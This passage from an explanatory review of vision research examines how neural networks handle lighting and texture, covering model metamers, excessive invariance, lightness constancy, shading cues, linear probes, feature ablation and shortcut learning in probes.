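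A network's failure on this test is also limited evidence. It shows that the network's features are not enough to explain recognition, but the brain may still use them. Feather and colleagues give an example from hearing, where there is good evidence that people use time-averaged statistics of sounds, even though they cannot recognise speech synthesised to match such statistics.

They also raise the possibility that the brain recognizes objects without invariant responses, by keeping object and pose as separate parts of one response that can be read independently. The brain could then identify the object even though the full response changes with pose. This would explain why networks that discard information produce metamers that people reject.

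### Each network has its own blind spots

If networks trained on the same photographs all relied on one shortcut, an image that fit the shortcut for one network should often fit it for the others. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks. These networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but both they and people did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people's recognition of the metamers correlated strongly with other networks' recognition.

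Much of the disagreement between people and a network therefore seems to come from invariances peculiar to that network. Adversarial training probably removes some of these rather than adding new ones, since it made the metamers easier for other networks to recognise. A shared preference for texture may still contribute, but it cannot fully explain the metamers that look like noise, because other networks with the same preference would then have recognised them.

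Each person might also have peculiar invariances. This is hard to test because nobody can synthesise a picture from one person's neural responses and show it to another. Feather and colleagues answer that some fairly simple changes to networks considerably reduce their peculiar invariances, which suggests that these aren't an unavoidable part of recognising things.

### The objection that the images are unnatural

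A more practical worry is that the program starts from noise, and nothing requires the result to resemble a photograph. Even if a network treats natural images much as people do, the search could still find a strange picture that produces the right activations.

Part of this objection concerns the search. Feather and colleagues found that recognition stayed poor when they changed the optimisation procedure, and that small differences in how closely the activations matched did not predict which metamers people recognised. The strongest reply is that the same search, also started from noise, produced much more recognisable metamers for adversarially trained networks, so the starting point alone can't explain why people failed to recognise those from other networks.

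They also tried adding a penalty for rough, speckled images, which pushes the search towards smoother pictures. People then recognised a standard AlexNet's metamers more often, but still much less often than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet. A stronger penalty might produce pictures that people name easily, but that would be weak evidence in the network's favour, because the penalty would be adding information about natural images that the network's own responses don't contain.

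The other part of the objection is harder to dismiss, because one unrecognisable metamer refutes the claim that a network's invariances match people's but doesn't show how often the mismatch matters. The search doesn't sample evenly from all the matching images, and Feather and colleagues concede that this could affect how large the discrepancy looks from one network to another. Photographs of real surfaces such as bark don't look like static, so a network's metamers are only indirect evidence of the mistakes it will make on those surfaces.

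### One set of scores for any picture

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced examples that look much more like ordinary photographs. They used an invertible network, which turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values, and can turn the list back into the picture. The first 1,000 numbers are the class scores. The network doesn't use the rest, about 149,500 numbers for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, to classify the picture.

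The researchers took the scores, *z_s*, from one picture and the other numbers, *z_n*, from a second, joined them, and ran the network backwards, without any search or added noise. The resulting pictures looked like the second picture, but the network gave them exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, between those of VGG-19 and ResNet-18, so it was not simply a bad classifier. ResNet-152 is not invertible, but a search for similar pictures with that network found ones whose scores were approximately equal.

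A network inevitably loses some information when it reduces a picture to 1,000 scores. Jacobsen and colleagues call its invariance excessive when the output stays the same despite changes that alter the right answer. They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the labels but not for using every feature that could predict them.

Suppose half of the training pictures show cats and half show dogs, and either the fur or the ears would identify the animal every time. The label then contains one bit of information, and both features provide the whole of it. A network that puts only the fur into *z_s* has nothing left to gain from the ears, so they may stay in *z_n*. Replacing a cat's ears with a dog's then leaves the scores unchanged. In the notation of information theory, with *y* for the label and *x* for the picture,

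*I(y; x)* = *I(y; z_s)* + *I(y; z_n | z_s)*.

The last term is the information that *z_n* adds once *z_s* is known. In the example it is zero, even though *z_n* alone identifies the animal perfectly.

Their remedy is to train a second classifier to guess the label from *z_n*, while training the network to make that classifier fail. If the network succeeds, *z_n* can no longer hold information about the ears. They prove that the scores then keep all the information about the label when the pictures change, provided the change doesn't make *z_n* more informative and meets one further condition on how the two parts combine.

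Adversarial training is a less reliable fix for this problem than the metamer experiments might suggest. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist all changes below a fixed size can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the correct label but leave the network's answer the same. For example, a short extra stroke may turn a 1 into a 7, and a network trained to ignore every change of that size must also ignore the stroke. The two findings are compatible because such training can still remove many of the invariances that produce noise-like metamers.

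### Letting people guide the search

All these methods use a network to define which pictures are equal. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a photograph and uses people's answers to find how far it can change before they notice. A network supplies only the directions of change. The researchers computed Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs at an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A statistical procedure then found three patterns of variation in each layer's matrices, and the program could increase or decrease any one of them in a photograph.

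Eight people saw the original and the altered picture in either order, then saw one of them again and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and one mistake made it larger. The alteration settles at the size where people have a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row, or an accuracy of √0.5, about 71%, on each trial. The pictures appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. The thresholds below are in standard deviations of each pattern across the 1,000 photographs.

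| Layer | 4 degrees | 8 degrees | 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

People noticed small changes to the late statistics but missed very large changes to the early ones. No picture in a set of 1,000 can be more than about 32 standard deviations from the set's average, so the thresholds for the early statistics were beyond any value the photographs could have had. This also makes standard deviations hard to compare between layers. Kamao and colleagues therefore measured how much the altered pictures differed from the originals at threshold, using contrast and three standard measures of image similarity. The changes were again largest for the early layer.

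Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early statistics agree less well with human vision than its later ones, and suggest that the small filters in its first layer may be partly responsible. The metamer experiments, in which early stages did well and late stages badly, can give a different result because they test for the opposite fault. They look for changes that people notice but that don't affect the network's responses, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that affect the network's statistics but that people don't notice. Because their program changes a photograph only in ways that alter those statistics, it could find close agreement at a late layer even if people couldn't recognise that layer's metamers.

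## Testing whether a network's features survive a change of light and whether it uses them

Model metamers can expose differences that a network wrongly ignores, but each one comes from a single photograph, so they don't test how the network responds to a change of light. That test requires photographs of the same material, such as bark, under two different lamps. Researchers also need to compare the network's responses to those photographs with its responses to other pictures, because a network might respond similarly to every picture.

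### Crossing surfaces with lights

Suppose researchers photograph oak bark under an overhead light and again under a side lamp. They also photograph elm bark, which looks much like it, under the overhead light. They record a network's activations for all three pictures and compute two similarities. The same-surface similarity compares the oak under its two lights, and the same-light similarity compares the oak with the elm under the overhead light. The margin is the difference between them:

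*M* = sim(*f(s, c₁)*, *f(s, c₂)*) − sim(*f(s, c₁)*, *f(t, c₁)*),

where *f(s, c)* is the network's response to surface *s* under light *c*, and *t* is the lookalike.

A positive margin means the network tolerates that change of light for that pair of surfaces. Strict invariance also requires the same-surface similarity to be as high as a picture's similarity to itself. A network that responds identically to every picture has perfect same-surface similarity but a margin of zero.

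In the ridged-surface example, suppose the feature is contrast and similarity is minus the difference between two values. The steep ridges have a contrast of 0.58 with the lamp at 45 degrees and 0.33 with it at 30, so the same-surface similarity is −0.25. The shallow ridges have a contrast of 0.36 at 45 degrees, so the same-light similarity is −0.22 and the margin is −0.03. If the second lamp is at 15 degrees instead, the margin falls to −0.21. But if the network corrects for the lamp's angle, the values for the two surfaces stay at 0.58 and 0.36, so the margin is always 0.22.

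The lookalike should resemble the original in brightness, contrast and grain, because almost any network would have a positive margin if the lookalike were polished steel. The test should also include some lights that the network wasn't trained on, for the reason given in the last row of the table.

| What the network responds to | Lights from training | New lights |
|---|---|---|
| An invariant feature of the surface | Perfect same-surface similarity, positive margin | No change |
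| Image statistics alone | Margin shrinks as the statistics change more, and can be negative for close lookalikes | Same pattern |
| Statistics stored for each training light | Margin can be positive even for close lookalikes | Margin tends to fall, especially far from the stored lights |

A network that handles only the lights it was trained on can still learn to map the statistics of oak lit from overhead and oak lit from the side to the same response in its late layers. It would look invariant under those two lights, as the older histogram classifiers could.

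The choice of layer also matters, because a network that names both pictures of the oak correctly and with confidence will have similar class scores whatever happened in its earlier layers. Researchers should also report how often the margin is negative, since an average can hide failures on the hardest pairs. No network can pass for every possible pair, because painted stripes under one light can produce exactly the same picture as ridges under another.

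### A similarity of 0.97

A figure in *PI-Light* shows why the lookalike is needed. In that paper, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe new relighting software, which changes the light in a finished picture. To stop it from altering the scene as well, they penalise it during training for changing the last-layer activations of DINOv2. The penalty makes sense only if those activations hardly respond to light, so they compared four pictures.

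They compared activations using cosine similarity. For two lists of activations *a* and *b*, this is the sum of the products *a_i* *b_i*, divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

| Pair of pictures | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different light | 0.980 |
| Different light, another pair | 0.971 |
| Same light, one picture degraded | 0.898 |
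| Different light, one picture degraded | 0.877 |

The margin is about 0.08 when the degraded picture is the foil. Changing the light lowered the similarity by about 0.02, whether or not one of the pictures was degraded. Liang and colleagues describe the features as largely invariant to lighting and more sensitive to texture.

That is enough for Liang and colleagues, who only need a penalty that reacts more to damage than to light. It doesn't establish invariance in the sense of the crossed test, because their degraded picture, made by turning up a setting that degrades the program's output, still shows the same scene. A network that reacted strongly to such damage but could not tell one carpet from another would produce the same pattern of numbers.

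A cosine similarity of 0.97 also means little by itself. Suppose a network responds to oak with (10, 1) and to gravel with (10, −1). The first number is the same for every picture, so only the second can distinguish the surfaces. The cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, even though the two surfaces have opposite values on that feature. A different carpet of similar colour and weave, under the same light, might therefore score 0.99 against the original carpet, which would make the margin negative.

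The check is also very small, and Liang and colleagues had chosen the layer because it worked well in their program. DINOv2 learned from so many photographs that it would be hard to say which kinds of light were new to it. Repeating the check on the same pictures with a dozen lookalike materials added would be far more informative.

### Relighting pictures

A small change in activations may or may not change a network's answer. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on relit photographs. The models included several versions of CLIP and three that answer in sentences (LLaVA-1.6, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP). Performance dropped significantly under some lights, although the researchers had constrained the pictures to look natural and stay close to the originals.

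Liu and colleagues looked for lights that cause mistakes. Their result is good evidence that these models are not invariant to lighting, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would fail in ordinary rooms. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers relit the pictures with IC-Light, which in comparisons by Liang and colleagues sometimes changed the colour of a carpet or the gloss of an object as well as the light. If a relit picture shows a different material, a changed answer from the network may be correct. Real photographs of one surface under two lamps avoid this problem, as do computer-generated scenes, in which the researcher sets the surface and the light separately.

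### Working out the light

Rendered scenes allowed a more controlled experiment on lightness constancy, the ability to judge how pale or dark a surface is despite changes in lighting. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, gave the same task to people and to a convolutional network. Each scene contained a reference patch in the shadow of a large sphere and a second patch lit by a lamp. People adjusted the albedo of the second patch until both looked equally pale.

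The researchers scored the matches with the Thouless ratio. Let *r₁* be the albedo of the reference patch, *r_m* the albedo that the person chose, and *r₀* the albedo that would make the two patches equally bright in the picture. Then

*τ* = (log *r_m* − log *r₀*) / (log *r₁* − log *r₀*).

The score is 1 for choosing the true albedo and 0 for only matching brightness. If the reference albedo is 0.4 and the second patch receives twice as much light, *r₀* is 0.2. Choosing 0.25 then gives a score of log 1.25 / log 2, or 0.32.

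That was also the average score of the seven people in the analysis, though Flachot and colleagues give 0.38 in a later passage. The network averaged 0.79, which corresponds to choosing about 0.35 in the example. The researchers trained it on about 121,000 rendered scenes, for which they supplied the true albedo and amount of light at every pixel.

People and the network relied on different cues. In one condition, the researchers adjusted the cube around the second patch so that contrast with the immediate surroundings no longer indicated the patch's albedo. People's average fell to 0.09, but the network's score did not change significantly. In another, they removed the shadows from the floor, which had little effect on people but made the network much worse.

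The network's high score alone doesn't show that it is invariant to lighting, because the test scenes were new but their lights came from the same range as in training. The shadow experiment is more informative. Without the shadows, the network estimated that both cubes received about the same amount of light, so it treated the brighter patch as a paler surface. It had evidently been using shadows to estimate the light and correct for it. However, the correction is fragile, and the altered scenes were physically impossible, so the network may have failed partly because they were unlike anything in its training.

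People's low scores may be due more to the scenes than to human vision in general. The objects were matte geometric shapes on a flat screen, without highlights or binocular depth cues. In a real room, people might do better and use more of the available cues. Still, in these scenes, a network with better constancy than people was a worse model of how they judge lightness.

Flachot and colleagues also found a shortcut in the pictures commonly used for this kind of work. Ray tracing, which renders images by following simulated rays of light, tends to leave more speckle in shadow than in bright areas. The main experiment used a renderer without this fault. When the researchers trained and tested new networks on speckled pictures, the average score rose to 0.97, and it was still 0.95 without the shadows on the floor.

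To check whether the networks used the speckle, the researchers removed every other cue to the light. The networks scored 0.07, significantly above zero, while people scored 0.00. But 0.07 is tiny, and people had averaged 0.04 in the same condition with clean pictures. Ray tracing also simulates how light travels more realistically, so better shading could explain some of the rise to 0.97. Training the network on the same scenes with the speckle filtered out would help separate these explanations. Any crossed test with rendered surfaces needs a similar control, in which success should be impossible unless the pictures contain an unintended cue.

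### Shading as information

A network that ignored every effect of lighting on an image would lose useful information. Shading shows the relief of a surface, and shadows helped Flachot's network estimate the lighting.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, measured how much shading helps with recognising objects. They rendered 100 3D models from ten classes, such as elephants and mugs, from 12 directions each, and covered the objects with textures from other classes. One set of pictures kept the shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other. The other set had neither, so only the outline showed the shape. Five networks classified each picture, while people were told whether to name the shape or the texture.

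| | Without shading | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, answer matches shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks, answer matches texture | 27% | 19% |
| People asked for the shape | 87% | 92% |

The networks therefore gained more from shading than people did, but remained far behind. A network that responded identically with and without shading could not have gained those 11 points. Shading also reduced the networks' preference for texture, so conflict tests that use only silhouettes may exaggerate it.

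Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern. Their evidence is that shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% on unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, but made no difference on ordinary views. The networks gained more on ordinary views (12 points) than on unusual ones (8 points).

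This is suggestive, but people already scored 95% on ordinary views without shading, so they had little room to improve. The networks may also have seen too few elephants from behind for any cue to help much. Neither pattern directly shows whether an observer has worked out the object's structure.

Training can also encourage a network to keep information about light separate from information about the scene. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, using pictures from about 102,000 camera positions in a virtual house, each under ten kinds of lighting. Standard self-supervised training rewarded a ResNet-50 for responding similarly to pictures from neighbouring positions. The new version trained seven eighths of the network's output this way and trained the remaining eighth to group pictures by their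 lighting.

The researchers then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their output for each new task. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training | Objects in ImageNet | Objects in dark photographs | Type of lighting in dark photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.2% | 28.7% | 50.1% |
| Separate part for lighting | 21.7% | 28.9% | 52.8% |

The improvement on ImageNet is small but larger than the variation between runs. On the dark photographs, the classifier recognised objects best, scoring 29.9%, when it used only the part of the output devoted to the scene. Adding the part devoted to lighting lowered the score to 28.9%. The benefit on these photographs seems to come from separating the two kinds of information during training rather than from giving both to the classifier.

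Devoting half of the output to lighting lowered the ImageNet score to 19.4%. The benefit shrank to no more than the variation between runs when Zhu and colleagues simulated changes of light by adjusting brightness, contrast and colour, which doesn't move the shadows.

The experiment is evidence against the assumption that a network must discard information about light to recognise things well. But it doesn't show that the new training made responses to surfaces more stable, because none of these scores is a margin.

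### Information that a network has but may not use

Even a large positive margin would show only that a layer contains stable information about a surface. The network's answers may depend on something else. The usual way to find out what a layer contains is a linear probe, a simple readout that researchers add to a frozen network. If *z* is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes a score for each class *k*,

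*score_k* = *w_k* · *z* + *b_k*,

and the researchers train only the weights *w_k* and the constants *b_k*. If the probe does well on new pictures, a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer.

Zhu and colleagues used probes to track information about lighting through their networks. The probes' accuracy rose over the first three blocks of layers and fell in the last, by nearly half with standard training. Much of the information about lighting was therefore present in the middle of the network but harder to extract near the output. It may have been lost, or remained in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

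A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In the bark and gravel example, a network's output might depend only on shadow depth. A probe could still identify the bark from its grain, even though the network failed whenever the lamp moved.

Networks tested on images with conflicting shape and texture show a similar gap between the information a probe can decode and the cue their outputs match. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained probes to identify either the shape or the texture in Geirhos's conflict images. They also measured how often the networks' own answers matched each cue.

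| Network | Shape: probe | Shape: network's answer | Texture: probe | Texture: network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 16.4% | 65.6% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 11.7% | 80.9% | 48.4% |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to extract than texture, although the network's outputs favoured texture. The comparison overstates how much information the networks left unused, because the probes were trained on conflict images and the networks on ordinary photographs. But the networks' low shape scores don't mean that the shape information was missing.

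Hermann and colleagues also found that changes to the training pictures could make a ResNet-50 follow shape more often. Colour distortion alone raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%. Combining it with blur, noise, larger crops and longer training raised shape bias to 62.2%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. One motive for these changes was that photographs in large collections mostly show well-lit scenes, whereas people see things under much more varied light.

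Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They repainted photographs with several textures, then compared pairs of images that shared either the photograph or the texture. If a unit's responses to the two images are correlated across many pairs, the unit probably encodes something the images share. They used these correlations to estimate how many of the layer's 2,048 units encode each cue. For a standard ResNet-50, the estimates were 349 for shape and 692 for texture. After training on repainted pictures alone, they were 536 and 477.

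These figures estimate relative share, and the researchers did not identify 349 separate shape units. "Shape" here also may not mean the whole outline. Even a BagNet with nine-pixel patches, which can't combine them into an outline, was estimated to have 276 numbers for shape, not far below the 349 for ResNet-50. The correlation probably also reflects short contours and other local details that survive repainting.

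Islam and colleagues also trained a small readout to recover an object's silhouette from a frozen network's activations. In one example, a network trained on repainted pictures correctly classified a bird, but the readout recovered only part of the bird's silhouette. A network's classification can therefore match an object's shape even when a readout can't recover the full shape from the network's activations.

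Cutler and colleagues' work with ViT, a vision transformer, is often better evidence of what a network could do than of what it does. At first, ViT's answers matched the shapes in 62% of the shaded pictures. When the researchers retrained only the last layer to name shapes, the figure rose to 97.7%. They conclude that the earlier layers were already extracting useful information about shape.

The size of the gain is less certain. The pictures came from only 1,200 views of the objects, each shown with 100 textures, and the researchers describe holding out a fifth of the pictures, not a fifth of the objects. If they chose those pictures at random, nearly every view also appeared in the training set with other textures, so the new last layer could succeed by recognising familiar outlines. When it was trained only on ordinary views, it still named 92.4% of the shaded unusual views correctly,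 but these showed the same objects. Testing it on new elephants and mugs would give a fairer estimate.

### Changing a feature inside the network

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the network's answer changes. They can change the input, for example by removing texture from a photograph, but this may disturb several features at once. Intervening on the network's activations can be more selective.

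Suppose a probe finds that one direction in a layer's activations tracks shape. Let *u* be a list of numbers of length 1 that points in this direction. Researchers can remove the corresponding part of the activations with

*z′* = *z* − (*z* · *u*) *u*

and let the network continue from *z′*. If *z* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), then *z′* is (0, 4). If the network's answers become worse, something along that direction mattered.

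Researchers can instead replace the feature's value with its value from another picture. For example, they might replace the lighting value for a picture of bark lit from overhead with the value from a side-lit picture, leaving the other activations unchanged. The advantage is that the network normally produces each of these values, though the combination may still be unusual.

Such an intervention could help distinguish two ways of coping with a change of light. Removing a network's estimate of the lamp's angle should make it fail if it uses that estimate to correct for the light, but not if it relies on grain spacing, which may stay the same under every lamp. Flachot tested this idea at the input by removing shadows. Little published work seems to intervene on lighting features inside a network, although a limited search could have missed some.

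Removing a feature may not reveal that the network uses it if the network stores it more than once. Suppose two units both respond to grain spacing, and the network answers "bark" if either is active. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the network fail. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that grain spacing doesn't matter. The same problem arises if the intervention leaves behind a copy that a linear probe cannot find.

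Removing a direction can also wrongly suggest that the network uses a feature. If coarse-grained bark also tends to be dark, the direction that a probe finds for grain may carry some information about darkness, and losing that information alone could change the network's answer. A large change can also produce activations that the network never encounters, much as a grid of false edges can confuse a network that doesn't rely on shape. Researchers can compare the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size, and check that the network's other abilities remain intact.

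### When the readout learns a shortcut

A probe is trained on its own set of pictures, so it can learn a shortcut even when the frozen network provides better features. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid artificial textures over the small photographs in CIFAR-10, with a different texture for each of the ten classes. They then varied *p*, the probability that a training picture had its own class's texture, which they called the cue's precision.

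With *K* equally common classes, the texture's information about the class, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)].

For ten classes, this is zero when *p* is 0.1, because the texture then predicts the class no better than guessing. It is about 0.74 bits when *p* is 0.5 and 3.32 bits when the texture always matches.

The researchers trained probes on raw pixels and on frozen features from six pretrained networks, including DINOv2 and a public version of CLIP. They also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 from end to end, so that the features could change during training. They tested all the probes and networks on pictures in which the object and texture belonged to different classes.

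| Training pictures with matching texture | Frozen: names object | Frozen: names texture | End to end: names object | End to end: names texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 5% | 31% | 7% |
| 50% | 51% | 18% | 15% | 56% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% | 9% | 75% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

The frozen features were the same in every row, so only the probes' training can explain the fall from 57% to 11%. Information about objects was available throughout, but the probes learned to ignore it when texture perfectly predicted the label. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show what the frozen networks originally learned to use. When texture was unreliable, their probes did best if shape was easy to extract from the features, as measured in a similar experiment with handwritten digits.

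Networks trained end to end relied much more on texture than those with frozen features when 50% or 75% of the pictures matched. This may be because their features adapted to the texture. But the networks also differed in size and previous training, and most of the frozen ones had learned from large collections of photographs. Training the same pretrained network with and without freezing its features would show how much freezing contributes to the difference.

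The same risk applies to probes for materials. If every training picture of oak has a side lamp and every picture of elm has an overhead one, a probe can learn to detect the light instead of the wood. This could happen even if the layer also contained a perfectly invariant feature for oak, and the probe would still do well on new pictures with the same pairing. The probe's training pictures should therefore show every material under every training light, and its test pictures should include lights absent from the training pictures of both the probe and the network.

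Later training can also undo a good rule. Park and colleagues further trained the end-to-end networks that had been trained with 10% matching textures, this time on pictures in which texture reliably indicated the object. After one pass through these pictures, the share of conflict images in which the networks named the object fell from 31% to 5%, and after 48 passes it was zero. The textures were artificial and unusually easy to learn from, so tolerance to lighting might last longer. But a network that recognised tiles under many lamps could still lose that ability after further training on pictures from a factory with only one lamp.
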